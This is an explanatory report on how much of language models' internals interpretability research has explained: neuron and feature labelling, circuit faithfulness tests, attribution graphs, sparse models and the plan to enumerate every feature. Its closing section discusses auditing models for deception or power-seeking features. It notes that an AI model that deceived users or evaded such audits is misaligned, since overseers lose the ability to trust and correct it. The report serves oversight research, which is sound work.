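Most of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons were poor. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8, meaning the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the project, now puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. The low scores were partly due to the model writing the descriptions. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote them, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4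 did.

Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller model, with one layer and 512 neurons. One of the researchers scored neurons and SAE features by hand, without knowing which was which, on a rubric that went up to 14. A part scored higher if the researcher had a confident, specific hypothesis about it that fitted both the passages that activated it and the tokens it made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher could form no hypothesis about it. The median SAE feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small, at 162 neurons and features in total.

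In an automated version of the second half of the rubric, Claude used a part's description to guess which tokens the part made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. This gap between features and neurons is much narrower than in the hand scores. Results like these persuaded much of the field to study SAE features instead of neurons.

### The argument that neurons were readable all along

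Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026 as a working hypothesis, argues that this was a mistake. It begins with InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers first described many of these problems. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since invented to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

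Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which gives more direct evidence about superposition. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If a network packs unrelated features together when it runs out of neurons, many neurons in the small versions should have responded to arbitrary mixtures of features instead.

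The essay also reinterprets the field's two best-known examples. The first is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The second is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

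For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation in these models can be positive or negative, and the audit counts each sign separately as a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

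Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", an offshoot that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might well call it an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the apparent mixtures that remain.

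Cammarata acknowledges that the number of jobs a neuron has depends on how strictly one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, so a strict rater could count three jobs and a lenient rater one job with offshoots. The automated tool looked only at the preceding text, so it mistakenly listed unrelated jobs for this neuron when the neuron was often just predicting the word "boat". In sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, but the samples were small. Cammarata advises treating any single score as a rough guide.

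A lenient standard makes it easy to find a connection after the fact, because almost any two things have something in common. A useful explanation predicts something new. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, it should also respond to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, which a researcher can check with a few new images.

### Whether superposition was the wrong diagnosis

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things.

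Bricken and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that training can favor a neuron with two jobs even when there is only one neuron and nothing overlaps. In their example, the neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each have a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain in that case and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors this arrangement.

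This supports Cammarata's point that messy neurons were never proof of superposition. It also implies that combining unrelated things can lower the loss, though Cammarata says such combinations are rare. Both can be true if related situations tend to be followed by similar tokens, because combining them would then lower the loss more than combining unrelated ones.

Neurons with clear meanings would not rule out superposition either, since a model could also use combinations of neurons. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found an SAE feature for Arabic script that had sizable weights on 27 neurons and no neuron of its own. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They interpreted this as superposition, reasoning that languages can share a neuron because a text is seldom in two at once. On Cammarata's view, the neuron could equally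 represent one broad concept in a network with limited capacity. But removing the Arabic direction from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters in particular, so the model was using a distinction that no single neuron made. Cammarata concedes that it is still an open question how much such combinations matter in modern models.

### What the pruning result adds

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

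The result matters because descriptions fit strong activations best. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in SAE features. When their Arabic feature was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, against 98% when it was strongly active. If weak activations hardly affect the model, a description can ignore them and still explain most of a part's effect.

A 2.9% increase in loss may not be small, though. On the previous section's invented scaling curve for SAEs, the pruned model would perform about as well as one trained with 9% of the compute, or 30% on a steeper curve with an exponent of −0.10. The equivalent loss of compute may well be smaller on Qwen's real curve, but the weak activations do contribute to the model's performance, and an auditor would want to know how.

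inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models and found that the figure of 92% depends on what one counts. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but it also left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

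Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone following what the largest model does with one word would therefore have about twenty times as many active neurons to consider, even though the smaller share makes the model look easier to interpret.

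Routing may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, all of that expert's neurons will seem to be about law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. It has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the input token.

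### How well Goodfire's descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. In one of three tests of the descriptions, a judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This is far better than the 2023 results, but using random text makes the test easy. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a hundred, and the judge flags 95% of those passages and 5% of the others, then among 10,000 passages it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. About five in six of its flags would be wrong, which would be a serious problem for someone monitoring a model for a rare and dangerous kind of thought.

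In the second test, the researchers deleted a neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a judge had predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. The test is more demanding than detection because the predicted activations have to work in place of the real ones. It covers only strong activations, and only one neuron at a time.

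Agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This partly addresses the concern that a description only summarizes the passages used to write it, since new text that fits the description also activates the neuron. But text that doesn't fit the description might activate the neuron too, and an auditor would most want to find those unexpected triggers.

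testingthewaters objects that all such results depend on the texts examined. Interpretability was supposed to explain how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that does one thing in ordinary text might do another elsewhere. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, the odd tokens known to make models malfunction, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should help a researcher predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would.

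Before the companion paper came out, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Leo Gao, who worked with Cammarata on the 2023 project, had reached the opposite conclusion to Cammarata's a year earlier. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for which Gao was the corresponding author, describes neurons as activating in unpredictable patterns that don't match human concepts. It proposes training models with few connections so that their circuits are easier to read. If Cammarata is right, such training is much less necessary.

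However, according to inneratom-ai, the research group Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful. Cammarata has also said that some readers took the essay too far, and that it does not offer a full solution.

### Random networks and repeated runs

A good explanation score should mean that a researcher has found something the model learned. Researchers can check this by scoring a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of their model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned in training, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code, and the team could make little sense of them.

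The single-token features show how a network with random weights can score well. Such a network still turns the word "file" into a characteristic activation, which an SAE can learn to recognize. The description "the word *file*" then predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly, although the feature reflects the input text and not anything the network computes. Later tests on randomly initialized language models confirmed that the usual average scores are often no guide to whether an SAE has found anything more complex than this. SAEs with random features have scored well too. The share of features that can be explained is therefore informative only to the extent that it differs from the share for a random network or a random dictionary.

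Bricken and colleagues had other evidence that their features were real. The features' effects on the output made sense, and the SAE had not used those effects in training. They also compared two models that differed only in their random starting points, training an SAE on each. For a typical feature in one model, the best match in the other had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic feature reappeared with a correlation of 0.91. The features were therefore more repeatable than the neurons, but a typical match was far from exact. Either the models or the SAEs could have caused the differences.

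Many entries failed to recur across Delisle and Tan's runs even though every run used the same model, so the SAEs must cause at least part of the differences. Two teams studying the same model could each explain 90% of their own SAE's features and still have substantially different lists. Goodfire's approach has an advantage here, because everyone who studies a given model has the same neurons.

The size of the dictionary also changes the count. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Each of these features counts as an explained part, so a researcher could raise the share of parts explained by training a dictionary that splits easy features more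 finely.

### From labeled parts to an explained model

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. This figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true because they have different denominators. Cammarata's is the share of neurons that have a recognizable job, while Hilton's is a share of the whole model's workings, including how hundreds of thousands of active neurons combine to produce each word. Researchers could label every neuron correctly and still leave almost all of those workings unexplained.

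The number of unlabeled neurons is also large. The biggest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, according to inneratom-ai. If 3% of them resisted explanation, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen, that would be about 40,000 neurons, and we couldn't tell from the count whether they were trivial or the ones an auditor most needs to understand. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure with its own labeling study.

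Bricken and colleagues suggested testing how much a set of labels explains together by replacing *all* of a layer's activations with values predicted from the labels and measuring how much worse the model becomes. They estimated in 2023 that the test would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens. Goodfire's 73% comes from the same kind of test on individual neurons. Errors that are tolerable in one neuron could easily add up across a layer, so a high score on the full test would be much better evidence than a high share of labeled neurons.

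## How much of a model's behavior has been traced to mechanisms

Researchers need circuits to explain how a model's parts work together to produce an answer. They have to show that the model uses the circuit they propose, and then measure how much of the model's behavior it accounts for. Published figures range from under 10% to nearly 90%, sometimes for the same model, and much of the difference comes from what researchers count.

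### Three tests of a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out the usual tests in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 finishes a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". GPT-2, like most language models, is a transformer, which alternates between two kinds of layer. MLP layers contain the neurons and process each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens through units called heads, each of which reads from some earlier tokens more than others. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads that together find the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

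A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model does. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever the head contributes to every sentence. They then measured the gap between the raw scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 for the whole model, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The circuit alone averaged 3.10, which is 87% of the whole model's gap and corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1.

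A circuit is complete if nothing that matters lies outside it. Faithful circuits can fail this test when a model has spare parts. GPT-2 has three heads that copy the right name to the output, but when the researchers disabled all three, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. The test for completeness therefore disables the same set of heads, K, in both the circuit C and the whole model M, and compares what is left:

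incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average gap between the scores. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, and a researcher has found only one. That circuit is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher disables it everywhere, nothing remains of the proposed circuit while the model still answers correctly, so the incompleteness is large.

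With 26 heads, there are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But an automated search for the most damaging set found one with a score of 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The circuit can therefore miss a large part of the behavior in this test, even though it reproduced 87% of it in another.

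Minimality requires every part of the circuit to contribute. For each head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original gap. Faithfulness alone would not have led them to this circuit, because a smaller one, without the spare heads and the heads that push against the right answer, differed from the whole model by only 0.1. But it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

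The 87% applies to one kind of sentence, which the researchers generated from 15 templates, and they did not study the MLP layers in the same way. The circuit did help them predict a mistake. GPT-2 picks out the repeated name, so adding a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should confuse it. With that addition, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

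*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same three tests to a model that learns how to label things from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favor of the right label. A circuit of 189 heads outperformed the intact model, which is also a departure from faithfulness because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's weaknesses too. The larger circuit is also not small, and the paper concedes that its account falls short of the usual ideal of minimality.

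### One number for an explanation

A researcher could find the right attention heads and still be wrong about what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) was an early attempt to score an entire explanation, including its claims about what each part does.

One of its examples is a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Suppose an explanation claims that one head only checks whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. Then it shouldn't matter which string the head's output came from, as long as that string gives the same answer to the check. The procedure swaps in the head's output from a random string with the same answer. For parts that the explanation calls unimportant, it swaps in outputs from any string at all. It makes all the swaps the explanation permits at once, all the way back to the input, and measures the damage:

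share explained = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss after randomly shuffling which right answer is paired with each of the network's outputs.

An explanation that described two of the network's three main heads in detail scored 88%, and one that described all three scored 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. An explanation that said only that the whole network computes the whole answer would score 100%. So the percentages are comparable only between explanations that are about equally specific.

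The method did show that the standard explanation of induction heads was too simple. These attention heads continue repeated patterns. If "Aunt Sally" has already appeared in a text, they help a model predict "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. The standard explanation scored 35% on a two-layer model. Redwood's researchers raised the score to 86% by revising the explanation so that the heads could also compare several consecutive tokens and receive information by additional routes.

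A high score can be misleading. If a network has parts that make the right answer less likely, an explanation that ignores them may seem to account for all of the performance. The method also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the test data.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both this project and the GPT-2 circuit, later wrote that causal scrubbing had given mediocre results for that circuit too. He said such results led Redwood to abandon interpretability research within months. He thought other researchers had been slow to adopt the method partly because it made their explanations look bad, "because they actually are unimpressive". Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

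### How circuit tracing works

Anthropic's method explains one answer at a time instead of a whole task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. The Dallas, Texas and Austin example came from this work. The method has five steps.

The researchers start by training a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but instead of copying an activation, it predicts what an MLP layer will output from what goes into it, so its features stand in for a step of computation. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

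**ŷ**(ℓ) = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) **a**(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here **ŷ**(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ, **a**(ℓ′) lists the strengths of the features that read from layer ℓ′, and W(ℓ′→ℓ) holds their contributions to layer ℓ. A concept that persists across many layers can then appear as one feature instead of a chain of near-copies. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

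The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers. Small errors at each layer add up, so the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original.

To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the transcoder's errors by recording how far it was off at each layer and token and adding the difference back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives each token) at their original values. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

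They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors from the previous step. The edge from one feature to another equals the source feature's strength times the weight connecting them. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input because the researchers have fixed everything that would complicate the sums. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an output can't be traced back past an error.

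A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step is to prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered the score to 0.58. The researchers then group similar features by hand and suppress or activate the groups in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

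### What the coverage figures count

Ameisen and colleagues report several measures of how much their method captures. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and report another measure.

| What the researchers counted | Result | Where |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output reproduced (100% minus the normalized error) | 88.5% | 18-layer model |
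| The same | 78.3% | Haiku |
| Next tokens on which the replacement model and the original had the same top choice | 50% | 18-layer model |
| Input to influential nodes that did not come from errors | 80% | One graph, 18-layer model |
| Influence on the answer that can be followed all the way back to the prompt | 61% | The same graph |
| Edges that remain after pruning | About 0.2% | Typical graph |
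| Prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight | About 25% | Haiku |

The 50% figure is for the small model and covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly with at most 80% confidence. It is therefore not a rate for ordinary text, which also contains many easy tokens.

The 80% and 61% figures describe the same graph. The 61% is lower because it counts only unbroken paths, and a longer path has more places where it can run into an error. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, a path of three steps preserves 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence. Older transcoders that work on one layer at a time produce longer paths, so their two figures differ more. On the same prompt, 78% of the input to influential nodes came from features or tokens, but only 37% of the influence could be traced back to the prompt.

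Counting edges gives a tiny percentage even when the explanation is good, because most connections contribute almost nothing to a given answer. With the default settings, pruning keeps about one edge in 500 but loses only about 20% of the behavior the graph explained.

The figure of a quarter comes closest to measuring how much of a model's behavior has been explained, but it is also the least exact figure in the table. The team chose which prompts to try rather than sampling Haiku's behavior at random, and the researchers judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying". Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure therefore doesn't show that anyone understands a quarter of Haiku, and none of the other figures in the table measures a share of the whole model's behavior either. To estimate that share, a laboratory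 would need to draw prompts at random from real use, set a standard for a successful explanation beforehand, and report how often it met the standard.

Many of the failures occur because the graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they omit the explanation when the important step is determining where to attend. For the "Aunt Sally" pattern, Haiku's graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why an attention head attended to that earlier word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking option B as correct, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

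Errors can also hide the important step. When a request for malware was written with scrambled letters and capitals, Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognized the request. The transcoder probably did badly because such text is rare in training. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who will often care most about unusual prompts.

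Experiments on the original model give moderate support to the graphs. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

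Coarser tests worked well. For example, when the team suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features in their place, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step method and a shortcut together. Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have replicated and extended the work.

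Even a good graph can be simpler than the model. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, the cross-layer transcoder shows Copenhagen features leading to Denmark features. The single-layer version shows the two groups reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but leaves out part of the mechanism.

### Training models to have simple circuits

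OpenAI's researchers tried to make circuits simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and zeroed the rest. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

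The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else in the model at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

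The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Deleting only the few nodes in such circuits severely damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The other 32 are few enough for a person to examine and find out what else those parts do.

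Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. This explanation predicts that a long list will dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers had not used the failure to find the circuit.

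At a given size, a model with more of its weights set to zero predicts text less well. Larger models offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe the training as extremely inefficient and think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also fully explained only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

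A possible way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between them, so the sparse model helps explain the ordinary one. The 2025 results were preliminary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. If that holds for larger sparse models, researchers could report the share of weights they have explained, a measure that would not depend on the choice of tasks or prompts.

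### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

Researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere start from an ordinary model and divide its weights into simpler pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each table of weights as a sum of many subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ **u**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, **v**ᵢ, and writes one direction to its output, **u**ᵢ. For every token, a second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates toward zero while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same without the unneeded subcomponents.

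The output has to stay the same when any combination of unneeded subcomponents is removed. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both has no effect, so a simple test would classify both as unneeded even though removing only one changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also search for the most damaging combination at each step of training. This partly fixes a weakness of causal scrubbing, which can overlook parts that work against each other.

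They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert between tokens and activations. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents in total and 205 on a typical token. They converted its loss to equivalent training compute, using the original model's own training curve:

| Subcomponents left in place | Loss | Share of pretraining compute recovered |
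|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% shows that the pieces add up to nearly the right weights, but it doesn't measure how well a short explanation works, because it uses all the pieces at once. A person tracing one answer would want to consider only the 205 or so pieces that matter, and with only those the figure is 12% or less. That is close to the 10% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The result is more impressive than this comparison suggests, because OpenAI replaced the activations at just one layer, though GPT-4 is a much larger model.

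The decomposition also fails under strong attack. When researchers searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents to remove, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps and by 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable, but they have not settled how much resistance a good decomposition should have. For now, these subcomponents are unneeded under most removals but not all, so an auditor couldn't safely ignore them.

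The researchers used their understanding of the subcomponents to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in emotion predictions. A successful edit is evidence that researchers know what a part does well enough to change it, but this was a single demonstration on a small model.

### Whether the circuit is the only one

A circuit that passes the tests may not be the only possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate. They found that several incompatible circuits reproduced the same behavior without error, and that a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Incompatible explanations may agree on every test prompt but predict different behavior on other prompts. Researchers can try to distinguish between them by looking for prompts on which their predictions differ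 and running the model on those.

The problem also occurs in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons like those a circuit study would report, from pretrained models in three families, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. Explanations of confident answers therefore deserve somewhat more trust than, for example, an auditor's explanation of why a model hesitated over a harmful request.

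The result also depends on how researchers run the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible methodological choices and found that the circuits changed and were not interchangeable in function. It builds on work by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of how researchers disable the rest of the model.

Changing the prompts can also have a large effect on faithfulness scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated search to look for small circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. A circuit found on standard sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.41 on a variant with filler. The circuit found on the filler variant scored 0.33 on the standard sentences, higher than the circuit found on them. So the low scores partly reflect a poor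 search, and do not prove that GPT-2 uses a different mechanism for every variant.

To test whether a method recovers the right circuit, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal tests to six published circuits, some of them synthetic. A circuit discovered for completing code documentation passed the test for minimality. But two of the six circuits matched the model about as well after 20% of their edges were removed, so their published versions included many unnecessary edges. Synthetic circuits are known with certainty, but they are tidier than any circuit a large model is likely to learn on its own.

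A new version of a model may also solve the same task differently. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting points. The runs had similar accuracy on a task, but some needed one attention head for it, some two, and some at least three. A laboratory that has traced a circuit in one model would therefore have to check it again after retraining.

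He and colleagues also worked out how much evidence a claim about a circuit requires. They define a circuit's size as the smallest number of heads that carries the relevant information in more than a chosen share of tests, such as 90%. If the best pair of heads succeeds 90.1% of the time, the size is two, but if it succeeds 89.9% of the time, the size is at least three. A small sample easily gives the wrong answer so close to the threshold. Estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims of this kind 38% of the time.

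The average number of experiments needed is at least

log(1/α) / D

where α is the accepted risk of a false claim and D is the average amount of information each experiment provides against the nearest alternative that would make the claim false. With a 5% risk and a D of 0.01, that is about 300 experiments. Near a threshold, D shrinks with the square of the distance to it, so halving the distance quadruples the number.

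The procedure certified 220 of 223 claims in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and about nine in ten required roughly the resources the researchers had predicted. Laboratories could use it to report an error rate for each circuit. But each certificate covers one narrow claim, so even hundreds of them would leave most of a large model's behavior unexplained.

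## Listing every feature to rule out danger

A traced circuit explains what a model does on the prompts researchers tested. Anthropic's researchers hoped eventually to make a much stronger claim, such as that a model will never deliberately deceive its users in any situation. Enumerative safety would establish such a claim by listing all of a model's features and checking that none of them can lead to the behavior.

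### The argument step by step

The plan to list every feature goes back to Anthropic's 2022 work on toy models of superposition. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described it as a "north star" for the company's interpretability research. Machine learning normally looks at average performance on familiar data, but a promise that a model will never lie concerns the worst case on unfamiliar data. Olah suggested that researchers might cover all of a model's behavior at once by enumerating over a complete set of its features. The essay calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working.

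Its attraction is that features might be countable when situations are not. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and no set of tests could cover more than a tiny share of them. Ten billion features would be a short list by comparison. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can list all of the model's features.
2. They can understand what each feature does.
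3. The model can't behave dangerously without using a feature that they would recognize as dangerous.
4. Checking the list therefore supports a claim about every situation.

Anthropic's researchers recognized in 2022 that a model needs to represent deception to follow the plot of a novel, so the simplest check, confirming that the list contains no feature for deception, would not work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time, and treated the finding as unsurprising. A useful claim would have to be about how the model uses such features, for example that the ones for deception never influence what it tells a user about its own work. To support such a claim, researchers would need to know how the features connect as well as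 what they are. Amodei's hope of systematically blocking all jailbreaks depends on a similarly general claim.

### Testing whether a list is complete

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To test completeness, they chose concepts that the model clearly knew and looked for matching features. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then described each feature, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept or some part of it.

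Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE. This is direct evidence that current methods cannot list every feature, even for a subject that ordinary text covers well.

The test is limited because somebody has to supply the concepts. It can prove a list incomplete, but a perfect score would show only that the list contains everything the testers thought of. Olah and others wanted to list every feature largely because doing so might reveal dangers that nobody had thought of.

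The researchers then asked what determines whether a concept gets an entry. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing words with few other meanings, and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often nearly always had an entry, and those that appeared rarely did not. The frequency threshold was roughly the same in all four categories.

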